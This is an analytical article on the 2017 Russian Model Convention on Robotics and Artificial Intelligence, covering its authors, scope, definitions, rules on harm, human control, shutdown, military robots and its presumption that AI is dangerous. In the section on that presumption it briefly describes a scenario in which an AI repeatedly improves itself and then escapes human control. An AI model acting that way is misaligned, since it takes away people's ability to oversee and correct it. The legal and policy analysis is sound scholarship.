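# The Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence: a Russian draft of 2017

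## Origins, authors and scope of the draft

The Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence (in Russian, *Модельная конвенция о робототехнике и искусственном интеллекте*) is a set of 42 draft international rules on making and using robots and AI. Two Russian lawyers, Andrey Neznamov and Victor Naumov, wrote it. It came out in November 2017 in *Информационный бюллетень новостей и публикаций о регулировании робототехники и искусственного интеллекта*, Robopravo's digest of news and articles on regulating robots and AI. Robopravo (the Research Center for Problems of Regulation of Robotics and AI) is a Russian non-profit organisation that Neznamov headed at the time.

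A model convention is a text offered to states, or to anyone else, to adopt or borrow from. Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that join it, it has no legal force of its own. *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies* (Tereschenko and Tokolov, 2025) explains that the Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a grouping of former Soviet republics, approves non-binding model laws so that its members end up with comparable rules. The Assembly is an interstate body with a mandate to do this, but Robopravo had no such mandate. Its draft begins like a treaty, with "We, the participants in this convention", although it was a proposal by private authors. The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024, which *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025) calls the first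 binding international AI treaty.

### From a Civil Code bill to an international draft

The convention grew out of an attempt to change Russian civil law. In December 2016 the law firm Dentons drew up a robotics bill for Grishin Robotics, a company founded by the internet entrepreneur Dmitry Grishin. The bill's central idea was the "robot-agent", a robot that could hold property and enter transactions in its own name. Arkhipov and Naumov, who wrote the bill, described the work in a 2017 article, *Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in legal context*. They had deliberately kept to simple amendments to the Civil Code, to start a debate, and expected a special robotics law to follow. They also argued that national law would not be enough and that robotics would need some unification of law between countries, for example to cover unmanned devices that deliver cargo across several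 jurisdictions.

Neznamov and Naumov, both lawyers at Dentons, founded the Robopravo centre in early 2017. In September that year the firm and the centre signed a cooperation agreement. In its press release, Dentons (2017) described Robopravo as a virtual platform for robotics experts that drafts legislation, studies foreign law and looks into particular uses of robots in Russia. Two more people from the firm helped to prepare the November digest.

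A representative of Robopravo told RBC, a Russian business news outlet, that the bill gave the "push" for the convention but that the two texts barely overlap in content. The representative said the bill had set off a wide discussion, and people had begun to ask about laws on robotics in general, beyond amendments to one code. Robopravo reprinted RBC's article of 20 November 2017 in the digest.

The bill concerned a new kind of participant in commerce, while the convention is largely about safety and conduct. The two overlap in places. The bill would have forbidden anyone to build functions meant to harm people into civilian robots, and article 7 of the convention contains a related ban. Article 29 also allows for robots to be independent persons where national law expressly permits it.

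The title page, marked "Version 1.0", names only Neznamov and Naumov as authors. Dentons also named only these two in its announcement, which McNabb (2018) quoted in *The First International Convention on Robotics*, an article for the drone news site DroneLife. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC, 2019), a foreign-policy think tank, introduced the pair as the authors when it held a discussion of the draft. Vladislav Arkhipov might be mistaken for a third author. He was connected with the 2016 bill and appeared with Neznamov and Naumov on a panel about robot regulation in St Petersburg, which Robopravo reported in the same November digest.

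In his editor's note in the digest, Neznamov invited anyone to send comments. He was also due to present the draft at a social science conference in Paris at the end of December.

### Aims and sources

Neznamov and Naumov gave the convention four aims. The first was to identify the main problems that cyber-physical systems (systems in which software senses and acts on the physical world) might cause for society and law. The others were to bring together basic rules of robotics that experts had proposed at various times, to indicate possible solutions, and to start a discussion between experts of different countries that might lead to common ethical and legal ideas. They called the text a "document open for development". Eight years later, Neznamov and colleagues wrote that they had conceived the initiative to stir up discussion, which is consistent with the 2017 preamble.

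The preamble also gives the authors' reasons for thinking rules were urgent. They wrote that robots and AI might solve many accumulated problems, but that uses with catastrophic consequences for the whole human race could not be ruled out. Several states had begun to legislate, but international law offered no special mechanisms, and no agreements covered robots that could, by design and purpose, harm large numbers of people.

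Another reason concerns science fiction. Isaac Asimov introduced his three laws of robotics in a 1942 short story. As *Dissecting Robotics* (2017) summarises them, a robot should not harm a person or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must preserve itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Neznamov and Naumov worried that many people know about robots mainly from popular culture and might suppose that engineers everywhere build these laws into their machines, though nothing ensures that they do. They also drew on Asimov themselves. In the Realnoe Vremya interview *We must not allow to destroy mankind*, Neznamov described the convention as a collection of rules by people ranging from Asimov to members of the European Parliament.

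The parliamentary source was a proposed European charter on robotics, part of the European Parliament's work on civil law rules for robots, which Robopravo had translated into Russian. Tereschenko and Tokolov correctly date the Parliament's resolution on those rules to 16 February 2017, while RBC's article misdates it to February 2016. The date matters slightly for the history because the resolution came after the Grishin bill and only nine months before the convention.

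Dentons also named as a source the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which McNabb traces to a 2017 conference. Neznamov told Realnoe Vremya that South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter, announced in 2007, was, as far as he knew, the first attempt at a single set of rules of this kind, but that almost nobody had seen it in detail. He had a copy in Korean.

It is harder to establish how much of the convention is new, because its 42 articles carry no references. The best guide is the announcement that McNabb quotes. In it, Dentons listed the "black box", the "red button" and the identification of robots as existing approaches, and described the category of higher-risk robots and a "presumption that conscious interaction with AI is dangerous" as new. The latter seems to combine two separate rules. In the Russian text, AI technology is presumed dangerous under article 31 until someone proves otherwise, while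 article 32 requires that people know of, and consent to, their interaction with AI.

### The 42 articles and their status

The articles fall into seven groups:

- Introductory provisions (1–5): the people and machines covered, terminology, and the place of national law.
- Safety (6–17): harm, risk, access to data and systems, human control, the black box and the red button.
- Creation of robots (18–21): the duties of those who develop, make and fund them.
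- Use of robots (22–29): human rights and dignity, identification, predictability, responsibility.
- Development of AI (30–33): caution, the presumption of danger, informed interaction.
- Military robots (34–37): the laws of war and responsibility for war crimes.
- Development of the rules themselves (38–42): adoption, institutions and revision.

Under article 38, in the last group, anyone involved with robots may declare, while the rules are not binding, that they apply all or part of the convention. A manufacturer could announce, for example, that its machines keep a record of their actions as article 16 requires, without mentioning the other 41 articles. The draft has no procedure for checking such declarations. It also has no provisions on signature, ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes, all of which a treaty would normally need.

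Article 39 allows any jurisdiction, and any community of people who create or use robots, to use the rules as a basis for unifying its own with those of others. A trade association could therefore adopt the text as readily as a parliament. This suits a draft without official backing, because it can have some effect before any government acts. However, different groups may adopt different parts, which would work against the unification that the article is meant to promote.

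For the longer term, the Model Convention calls on everyone in the field to support common international rules and compatible technical standards (article 40). It also calls for new intergovernmental and non-governmental institutions, perhaps within existing international organisations (article 41). The heading of article 41 refers to one supranational institution, but the sentence under it refers to several, and neither specifies their powers. Begishev and Kiiko (2026) make similar proposals for the BRICS group of states, which includes Russia, China and India, recommending model legislation, specialised coordinating bodies and universal technical standards for robotics.

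Article 42 allows any provision to be corrected or supplemented, so that the rules can keep up with current ideas about robots and AI. According to RIAC, after the 2019 discussion the authors planned a revised version that would take account of the participants' proposals.

### Whom and what the rules cover

Article 1 lists the people and bodies concerned: researchers, developers, funders, manufacturers, owners, operators, state authorities, users, and anyone else who interacts with a robot. Under article 4, the rules apply to all of them. Article 5 requires those who create, introduce or use robots to know and obey the law of the place where the robots operate, and to take account of other applicable norms, including ethical and religious ones. The convention therefore supplements national law.

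Tereschenko and Tokolov objected that a draft CIS model law on AI technologies, which has a list very similar to the convention's, gave duties to everybody at once. They pointed out that a person who merely funds research can hardly ensure the maximum security of people, society and the state. The same objection applies to Article 6 of the convention, which calls for maximum security in almost the same words and does not specify who must provide it. It has less force against some later articles, where Neznamov and Naumov singled out the creators of robots, or the developers and funders of AI.

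Article 2 of the convention applies to robots "in the broadest sense", whatever their purpose, danger, mobility or autonomy. The word "robot" also covers robotised mechanisms and cyber-physical systems, including those with AI. Under article 3, the word has whatever meaning people generally accept in the particular country, for the particular model of robot, or both. Where no such meaning exists, readers may use international standards, and the authors suggest ISO 8373:2012, a vocabulary of robotics from the International Organization for Standardization.

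In Russia the two routes gave much the same result, since a national standard based on ISO 8373 had been in force since January 2016. ISO withdrew the edition the draft cites, *Robots and robotic devices* (2012), in November 2021. Article 3 is best read as now referring to the successor edition, because it allows for existing standards in general and gives the 2012 edition only as an example.

Under the current ISO definition, which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) quotes, a robot is a programmed mechanism with actuators and some autonomy, made to move about, handle objects or position things. A small wheeled delivery vehicle with cameras and motors clearly meets this definition. If it took a parcel across a border, article 2 would cover it on both sides.

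Suppose a person steers the vehicle remotely for part of the way. ISO (2021) classes a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device", a mechanism that uses robotic technology but lacks some characteristic of a robot. One country might treat the steered vehicle the same way, while its neighbour might call it a robot. Article 2 partly prevents this disagreement, since it disregards autonomy and counts robotised mechanisms as robots. But article 3 also leaves the meaning of "robotised mechanism" to national usage, so the two countries could still disagree.

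Even if they agree, the operator's duties change at the border. The vehicle must keep its black box throughout the trip, but local law determines how the authorities obtain the record and what limits apply to using confidential information that the cameras collect. Arkhipov and Naumov had used this case to argue for unification. The convention sets a common minimum for it and leaves much of the rest unchanged.

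A chatbot with no body is harder to classify. It has no actuators, so it is not a robot by the ISO definition, and it is probably not a cyber-physical system either, because it only exchanges text with people. Articles 30 to 32 would still apply, because they concern AI as such. Its developers would have to presume it dangerous, and people would have to know that they were dealing with AI and consent to it. Article 33 extends the rules on robots to AI, but only for cyber-physical systems. On this reading, a chatbot is covered by the short chapter on AI but not by the long one on safety, which includes the duty to keep a record of a robot's actions.

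National usage could change that result. In *Defining 'robotics' for legal responsibility*, Ivanova, Arzhilovskiy and Kalashnikov (2025) describe an approach common in English-language writing, which defines a robot as something that senses, thinks and acts. This can include things without bodies if they take in data, process it and respond in an externally noticeable way, so a chatbot might well count as a robot. But South Korea's 2008 law on intelligent robots defines such a robot as a mechanical device that moves by itself, which would exclude a chatbot.

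### The dispute over definitions

RIAC discussed the draft on 20 May 2019. The participants agreed that experts had no common terminology for AI and robotics, and RIAC concluded that vague terms could become a "stumbling block" in the debate on the convention. It was also unclear whether AI and robotics formed a separate kind of technology or belonged with existing ones, such as information and communication technologies. The authors held that "robot" has no single definition and will not have one, which is the reason for article 3.

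This prediction has held up well so far. Ivanova and colleagues found in 2025 that legal scholars still had no universally accepted definition. They also note that the Russian government, in its 2020 policy concept for regulating AI and robotics, considered unified terminology unnecessary because the field changes quickly and rigid definitions could be a hindrance.

A convention may still need a definition of "robot". States can agree on a meaning for a single text without settling what a robot is, and article 2 is a partial attempt at this. In 2023 the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly took nearly the opposite view to the authors. It found, in guidelines that Tereschenko and Tokolov discuss, that the lack of a common understanding of terms was holding back a systematic approach to regulation, and it recommended a shared glossary.

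Another way to deal with the missing definition is to regulate particular kinds of machine. Elena Seredkina, a philosopher from Perm, told the RIAC meeting that German lawmakers do this, with rules for unmanned vehicles or for autonomous robot nurses. Parts of the convention come close to this approach. Article 17 requires a red button on robots that physically interact with people and are not under direct human control, and one can usually tell whether a machine fits that description without a general definition of robots. The missing definition probably matters little for such rules. It matters more for article 25, which generally requires that people learn that a device they are dealing with is a robot. Two states could adopt that article in good faith and still disagree about which devices it covers.

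## Rules on harm, human control and military robots

The safety chapter opens with Article 6, which requires people to create and use robots with maximum security for people, society and the state, and without harm to people, humanity, other living beings or their habitat. Nobody could follow this to the letter, since a robot that sprays orchards kills insects on purpose, and any heavy machine that moves among people may one day injure someone. Article 20 requires whoever creates a robot to always put human safety above every other aim. A designer who took this literally would build nothing useful, because even a delivery robot is safer if it never leaves its depot. Both articles make more sense as statements of priority. The rules around them contain tests that a manufacturer or a court could try to apply.

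### Deliberate harm and Asimov's First Law

Article 7 forbids the creation of robots able to harm a person purposefully and on their own initiative. If a guard fires a security robot's stun gun by remote control, the robot does not act on its own initiative. But the article forbids building a robot that can pick out an intruder and fire without an order, even if it never does, because the ban depends on what the robot is able to do. The ban does not cover a driverless car that hits a pedestrian because its cameras missed him, since the harm is not purposeful. The article leaves harm to property to national law.

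Unlike the ban in the 2016 robotics bill, article 7 is not limited to civilian robots, but it begins with an exception for anything the convention provides elsewhere.

Article 8 is one place where the convention provides otherwise. It deals with "intelligent robots", a term the draft never defines. Article 3 mentions "smart robots", which is a different word in Russian. Intelligent robots must not harm a person or humanity, or allow harm through inaction, unless the harm is forced and justified and helps prevent greater harm.

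Asimov's First Law contains both prohibitions but not the exception. Suppose a care robot sees a bookcase tipping towards a man and can save him only by a push that will break his wrist. The robot violates the First Law whether it pushes him or waits, but under article 8 it should push him.

Article 8 protects humanity as well as the individual. Asimov later added protection for humanity in a "zeroth law" that outranked his other three, but article 8 gives neither interest priority. The draft has no counterpart to his laws on obedience and self-preservation. Its articles on human control serve some of the same purpose as the obedience law, but they concern how people build and run robots.

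The exception for justified harm complicates article 7. A robot that can decide to hurt someone to prevent something worse can harm a person purposefully and on its own initiative. The opening words of article 7 presumably exempt such a robot, because otherwise the permission in article 8 would have no effect. But the robot could also use this ability wrongly. For intelligent robots, then, article 7 can hardly work as a ban on the ability, and preventing wrongful harm depends on how well the robot judges.

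The draft doesn't say how to measure "greater harm", and simply counting lives is controversial. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the armed forces shoot down airliners seized by terrorists, partly because the state would violate the passengers' dignity by treating them as mere objects to save other people. The Russian international lawyer Alexander Evseev (2025), in *"Beautiful future"? Artificial intelligence and international crimes*, recounts the case because opponents of autonomous weapons rely on the same idea of dignity. Depending on what "justified" means, Article 8 could permit the kind of killing that the German court ruled out.

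Under its last sentence, what counts as harm depends on the information available to the robot. If the care robot could not detect a child behind the man, the child's injury would not count against its decision. This is a fair way to judge a decision, but it gives manufacturers a reason to install fewer sensors, because fewer harms would then count against the robot's decisions. Article 20 counters that incentive, since a designer who puts safety first would not leave out a useful sensor to save money.

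People also have a duty to act under article 24. Anyone who can prevent or stop a robot from causing unauthorised harm to another person, including accidental harm, must do everything they can without endangering their own life or health. This includes a passer-by with no connection to the robot.

### The equal-risk rule

Article 9 says that in any process that involves robots, a person must not face a greater risk to life or health than in the same process without them. It is the most practical of the rules on harm because it compares risks instead of requiring that robots do no harm.

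Consider a city that replaces its taxis with a driverless service making the same journeys. All the numbers here are invented.

| People injured in a year | Human drivers | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 80 | 40 |
| Pedestrians | 10 | 8 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 64 |

Total injuries fall by 36%, so the service complies with article 9 if the article concerns overall risk. But suppose the city has 20,000 cyclists. A cyclist's average yearly risk of injury then rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,250, so the service breaches the article if it protects each person separately.

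The wording of Article 9 slightly favours reading it as a rule about individuals, because it compares the risk to "a person" with the risk that person would have faced without robots. However, the Russian word (*человек*) can also mean people in general, as it does elsewhere in the draft, so the wording is not conclusive.

If article 9 protects each person, the operator must reduce the risk to the cyclists, perhaps by making the cars slow down near cycle lanes, before it can rely on the lower injury total. If no such fix exists, the city has to keep human drivers and accept 36 more injuries a year. If only the total counts, the operator may leave the cyclists worse off indefinitely, even though they may never use the service. A sensible compromise would require both a lower total and reasonable steps to protect any group whose risk rises, but the draft does not include one.

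The article also doesn't specify the baseline for comparison. A driverless car might be safer than the average taxi driver but more dangerous than a careful one, and "without robots" could mean a comparison with either.

### Human control, the black box and the red button

Article 12 requires every robot to have protection against unauthorised physical and electronic access. Article 13 requires stronger protection for high-danger robots, meaning those able by design and purpose to cause serious or fatal harm, such as medical robots, implantable devices, highly automated vehicles and military robots. Everyone involved must presume that these robots are dangerous, and the authorities must set requirements and check compliance. This presumption is separate from the one about AI technology in article 31. Article 13's added requirements concern access by outsiders, so it mostly covers hacking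 and tampering and does not call for crash tests or clinical trials.

Article 14 goes much further. If a high-danger robot's design and purpose give it a potentially negative effect on a person, that effect may occur only under the direct control of another person.

A driverless car is a hard case for this rule. Article 13 lists it as high-danger, and driving always exposes people to possible harm. If that exposure is a "potentially negative effect", somebody must directly control the car whenever it moves, so it is no longer driverless. This is probably not the intended result, because article 17 expressly covers robots that are not under direct human control and article 15 accepts indirect control.

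A narrower interpretation limits article 14 to effects that a robot is designed to produce, such as a surgical robot's incision or a weapon's shot. Cars are not designed to hit people, so a car could drive itself. This interpretation fits the other articles better but still gives an odd result for implants. An implanted defibrillator is designed to deliver a painful shock within seconds of detecting a dangerous heart rhythm, and requiring another person to control each shock would defeat that purpose. If a life-saving shock does not count as a negative effect, neither does a surgeon's incision meant to help the patient, and the exception would then cover most of medicine.

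Article 15 is less strict and applies to all robots. People must be able to control them, directly or indirectly, as far as is possible and justified for that kind of robot. Evseev's example of a Mars rover fits this rule: an operator orders it to drive to a certain boulder, and the rover finds its own way around obstacles. Closer control may be impossible because of the long radio delay. That reason would not justify such limited control of a robot in a hospital corridor.

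Under article 16, robots must constantly record their operating conditions and everything they do. The people responsible for a robot and the competent authorities under local law must have access to this "black box". The article does not give injured people access, so a cyclist knocked down by a driverless car would depend on the police, a court or the company she wants to sue. The duty covers a robot's actions but not the reasons for them, so the record would show that the car braked late but not necessarily why. The article sets no minimum period for keeping the record and does not exempt simple robots such as vacuum cleaners.

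The "red button" of article 17 is a function for instant or emergency shutdown on demand. Cutting the power is usually the right response for an industrial arm on a factory floor, but a car on a motorway could drift out of its lane or stop in front of a lorry if its systems shut off. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 31 metres every second. Braking steadily at 3 metres per second squared, it would need about ten seconds and 155 metres to stop, preferably on the hard shoulder. The words "or emergency" leave room for such a controlled stop, so article 17 can work for cars if shutdown means reaching a safe state, which the draft does not define.

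The Model Convention also does not specify who may press the shutdown button. A passenger, a remote operator, a police officer and a pedestrian might all have good reasons to stop a self-driving car. Article 24 suggests giving many people access, because a bystander with a duty to stop harm needs some means of doing so. But article 12 suggests restricting it, because pranksters could misuse a button that anybody can press, and a hacker could use a remote version to halt a whole fleet at once. A designer could meet both concerns by giving people at the scene a physical button and tightly securing remote commands. The convention also leaves open whether a robot may delay the shutdown when stopping at once would cause more harm. Article 8 might require an intelligent robot to do so.

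### The military rules

The draft appeared in November 2017, the month when a new group of governmental experts was due to hold its first meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting particular kinds of weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), addressed to the treaty's parties, warned that such weapons could become a third revolution in warfare. Founders of robotics and AI companies signed it, including the founders of two Russian firms, NaviRobot and Promobot.

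Article 34 forbids using robots for military purposes in ways that break the generally accepted humanitarian rules of war. This adds little to international humanitarian law, which already limits the methods and means of war and protects civilians, whatever weapon is used.

Article 35 requires military robots to have built-in, unalterable limits that match the law of war wherever the robots operate. These limits would prevent a commander from ordering a robot to ignore the law, or a captor from reprogramming it to do so. But much of the law calls for judgement. Evseev notes that a machine might learn to tell a soldier from a civilian by outward signs and still fail to recognise a soldier who has laid down his arms and is now protected. Any programming errors in the limits would also be permanent. Unalterable limits are also hard to reconcile with article 21, which requires creators to make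 compliance possible with the convention's rules as later amended.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's provisional draft from December of that year, says that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. This formula is more workable because it restrains the machine and leaves people free to correct it.

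Article 36 bans using military robots to harm civilians. It is unclear whether the ban covers only deliberate attacks or also civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, which humanitarian law tolerates within limits. The article also requires the user to exclude or minimise harm to enemy personnel by every means possible in the circumstances. This goes beyond existing law, which forbids unnecessary suffering but generally allows attacks on enemy soldiers. If a robot could attack an armoured vehicle either while it is empty or after its crew returns, article 36 would favour attacking it while empty. Evseev reports a related argument from defenders of autonomous weapons, that machines may eventually do most of the fighting and spare the infantry, who suffer most of the losses in any war.

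Article 37 deals with war crimes "committed by robots". Responsibility follows the rules for war crimes by the people who control the robots. This works as long as there is such a person. Evseev sets out four degrees of autonomy that military writers distinguish:

- AI proposes targets and an operator decides.
- AI selects a target and an operator must confirm it.
- AI selects a target and an operator may cancel the attack.
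- AI selects a target and strikes without consulting anyone.

In the last case, the person "controlling" the robot may be only the commander who switched it on. Evseev would hold the manufacturer responsible for technical defects and the operator for misuse, but sees problems with both. Several companies in different countries may have written the software, and the International Criminal Court tries only individuals. Intent is also hard to prove. The court's statute treats a person as intending a result if they knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events, and a rare malfunction does not.

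Under Article 37, states should also treat the use of robots in a war crime as an aggravating circumstance. The Model Convention gives no reason for this. If a robot enabled an officer to kill on a larger scale, the scale of the crime would already justify a heavier sentence, even without this rule.

### Whether the draft bans autonomous weapons

None of the four military articles mentions weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Whether the convention allows such weapons depends on how these articles combine with articles 7 and 14.

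There is a fairly strong case that the convention bans autonomous weapons. Article 7 forbids anyone to create robots able to harm people purposefully on their own initiative, and it has no exemption for armies. Article 14 allows the harmful effects of high-danger robots only under direct human control, and article 13 gives military robots as an example of that class. A weapon that strikes without any human involvement would break articles 7 and 14. One that attacks unless an operator cancels in time would probably break article 14, since being able to cancel an attack is not direct control.

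However, article 7 gives way to other provisions of the convention, which could include the military chapter. Article 35 makes most sense if robots take some decisions themselves, because a robot that fires only when a soldier pulls the trigger has less need of built-in legal limits. Article 37 likewise implies that robots can "commit" crimes. On this reading, the convention accepts autonomous weapons and regulates them. Arguably, a weapon also does not act on its "own initiative" if a commander activates it and describes the kind of target to attack.

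The argument for a ban is stronger, mainly because article 14 has no exception clause. Nothing in articles 34 to 37 states that a robot may attack people without human control. Built-in limits are also useful on a weapon under human control, as a safeguard against an unlawful order. Still, lawyers who wanted to prohibit a whole class of weapons would normally do so explicitly in the chapter on weapons. A state that adopted the draft could defend either position in good faith.

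Even under the stricter interpretation, articles 7 and 14 would usually not cover a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, because the articles concern harm to people. Direct human control also does not guarantee a lawful or humane result. Evseev describes a German air strike in Afghanistan on a fuel tanker that the Taliban had seized. A German colonel had a subordinate ask an informant at least seven times whether civilians were nearby, yet by Evseev's account the strike killed 91 civilians. Defenders of autonomy add that operators suffer from stress and fatigue, while machines keep improving. In support of human control, Evseev cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of nuclear attack to be false and did not pass it on as real. Evseev concludes that people should keep "meaningful human control", which is close to the aim of article 14.

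Governments have not gone as far. The 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. Other weapons could still select and attack targets by themselves, subject to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a looser requirement than direct control. The text also weakens the argument about "own initiative", because a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

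On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, including a description of lethal autonomous weapons. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that the description covers weapons and components merely "operating together", so a loose network of sensors, software and launchers might qualify. Article 7 would be difficult to apply to such a network because it forbids creating a certain kind of robot, while no single machine in the network need have the forbidden ability and the machines might be combined only on the battlefield.

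The CCW's members then met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate new rules. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. On the stricter interpretation, articles 7 and 14 amount to roughly the same prohibition. Campaigners cited in Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) say that 130 countries support a legally binding instrument. But the members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. They agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Israel and Russia, where the Model Convention was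 written.

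## The presumption that AI is dangerous, responsibility and legal personhood

Articles 30 and 31 extend the convention's caution about military robots to AI in general, including systems with entirely peaceful uses. Article 30 requires developers, researchers and funders in AI and related fields to take account of public sentiment. It also denies them the right to disregard the opinion that AI may have irreversible consequences for humanity and carry existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. Article 31 requires the same people to presume that an AI technology, finished or still in development, is dangerous to people until someone proves otherwise.

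Article 30 requires fairly little, since a researcher who reads the arguments about existential risk and rejects them has not disregarded them. Public sentiment is harder to take into account because it differs from place to place. Naumov (2024), in *The right to refuse digital technologies in the field of artificial intelligence*, describes a study of 17 countries by the University of Queensland and KPMG. It found that people in the EU were more reserved about the benefits of AI, while people in South America and in Central and East Asia were more convinced that the benefits outweigh the risks. Article 30 has no rule for deciding which public's sentiment should count when a laboratory sells its products in all these places.

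### The argument for the presumption

Neznamov explained his thinking in his 2017 interview with Realnoe Vremya. Combined with article 31, it gives an argument with three premises:

1. Advanced AI could destroy humanity.
2. If there is any chance of this, even 0.000001%, lawyers must intervene.
3. The right way to intervene is to put the burden of proof on those who build AI.

Neznamov stated the first two in the interview. The third appears only in article 31, and he gave no separate argument for it.

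He supported the first premise with two kinds of disaster. In one, an AI that runs a power grid, a plane or a nuclear power station fails without any hostile purpose. In the other, which he took from the writers Nick Bostrom and James Barrat, an AI constantly builds better versions of itself until it is millions of times smarter than people, and then escapes control. A failed grid could kill many people but would hardly end the human race, so the premise depends on the second scenario.

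That scenario is more controversial. Nikitenko (2021), in *International Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that about 70% of surveyed researchers thought a "super-AI" possible. But the 2016 article cited for this is titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. The survey is also old for a field that changes so fast. Still, the premise is only that a catastrophe is possible, which is hard to deny.

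The second premise is weaker. A 0.000001% chance of extinction is one in 100 million, which equals 80 deaths on average with about 8 billion people alive. Suppose a law removed this risk completely but delayed driverless cars by a year, and that the cars would have prevented 500 road deaths in that year (an invented figure). The law would then lead to more deaths than it prevented. Neznamov himself told the interviewer that robots already help to save lives, for example by reducing road accidents, and called them "an absolute boon".

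A defender of the premise could reply that a count of living people understates the loss, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. But this reasoning can support almost any policy. Someone could claim an equally small chance that AI will one day save humanity, perhaps by stopping a pandemic, and conclude that the law must not slow AI down at all.

A better reply is that the true risk may be far higher. At 1%, the same calculation gives 80 million deaths, and the harm from a year's delay looks small by comparison. However, the case for intervention then depends on an estimate of the risk, which the second premise was supposed to make unnecessary.

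As for the third premise, the law has alternatives to demanding proof in advance, such as inspections, compulsory insurance or liability after an accident. The word "irreversible" in article 30 suggests the best reason to demand proof anyway, which is that liability works only if somebody survives to sue and somebody can pay. It also makes sense to put the burden on builders because they know their systems best and profit from them. Makers of medicines bear a similar burden, since they must show that a new drug is acceptably safe before they sell it. But the draft provides no equivalent for AI of the clinical trials they use to show this, or of the regulator who weighs a drug's risks against its benefits.

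### A spam filter and a power grid

Article 31 does not set a standard of proof, name anyone to judge the evidence or attach any consequence to failure. Article 13, which creates a similar presumption for high-danger robots, at least obliges the authorities to set requirements and check compliance. A developer could presume that a system is dangerous and still build and sell it without breaking article 31. The article also does not bind buyers. An electricity company that connects an AI controller to its grid has no duty under it unless the company also funded or helped to develop the system.

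The presumption covers a spam filter as well as the grid controller. If the developer must prove that a system cannot harm anyone, even the filter fails, because it might hide a hospital's message about a test result. If it is enough to prove that serious harm is unlikely, the filter's developer might do so in an afternoon, while the controller would need months of testing. The second interpretation makes the article workable because the evidence required grows with the possible harm, but the wording does not require that interpretation.

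The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead sets duties according to risk. It bans some practices outright, including, as Naumov mentions, manipulating people's behaviour and automatically sorting people to infer their political or religious beliefs. Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, explains in an article on principles for AI development that high-risk systems must be sufficiently transparent, accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack. AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply is high-risk, while the Act imposes almost no duties for an ordinary spam filter. The convention similarly singles out high-danger robots, but it does not grade AI.

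Grading mainly helps by letting regulators and engineers spend their time on the systems most likely to hurt people. It also reduces the harm done by excessive caution. Nikitenko's example is Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which limited cars to speeds as low as two miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead of each one to give warning. Nikitenko blames the law for the decline of the British car industry and for France and Germany taking the lead. The law was probably not the only cause, but treating every vehicle as dangerous does make vehicles less useful.

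The best case for a universal presumption is that nobody can reliably sort AI systems in advance. Companies have a reason to argue that their products belong in a lower class, and a general-purpose model might summarise emails one day and help to run a grid the next. The EU had to add separate rules for general-purpose models, which suggests that grading by use was not enough. Under article 31, no developer could ignore the question of danger just because a product was not on a list. A universal presumption with graded proof would keep much of this benefit with less burden. As drafted, however, article 31 would give authorities little to enforce, unlike the EU's rules.

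### Information and consent

Anyone who wants to question a developer's proof needs information. Article 10 requires all information about the danger that any robot poses to people, society or the environment to be open, free and easily accessible to everyone involved with robots. Taken literally, it would make the manufacturer of a surgical robot publish a security flaw before repairing it, which would help hackers. Article 11 protects privacy and other confidential information, but only information that robots collect and process, so it would not let the manufacturer keep the flaw secret. However, Article 10 sets no deadline, so it may let the manufacturer repair the flaw before publishing it, as software companies often do.

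Under article 27, people who interact with a robot must be able to understand how it functions, or to get enough information about this during the interaction. A pedestrian at a crossing, for example, needs to know whether a delivery robot will stop. A signal light could show this, so she does not need the robot's source code. Article 26 also requires a robot's functioning to be predictable in principle for its creators and users. A robot that keeps learning after its sale can meet this requirement only if its makers limit what the learning may change.

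Article 25 requires that people and other robots learn that they are dealing with a robot. It allows exceptions where the circumstances dictate them, or where the robot's purpose and particular conditions of use make the information unnecessary. An industrial arm, for example, needs no label. But a company could argue that its sales robot works only if customers take it for a person, and that the robot's purpose therefore exempts it. Article 32 closes this loophole for robots that use AI.

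Article 32 forbids any interaction between a person and AI unless the person knows about it and consents. It has no exceptions.

Suppose a woman walks past a city's street camera whose software recognises faces. If "interaction" means a two-way exchange, article 32 does not protect her, though it would protect someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. If it includes the analysis of a passer-by, the city must inform her and obtain her consent. A sign could inform her, but walking past it hardly counts as consent if the street leads to her home, and the software cannot exclude people who refuse without first analysing their faces to recognise them. The city would therefore have to switch off the face recognition.

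That may be a good result for face recognition, but the broad interpretation would also affect driverless cars, which have to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them and cannot get each person's consent first. The narrow interpretation gives no protection in a case where consent matters a great deal. An exception for systems that neither identify people nor keep their images would solve much of the problem.

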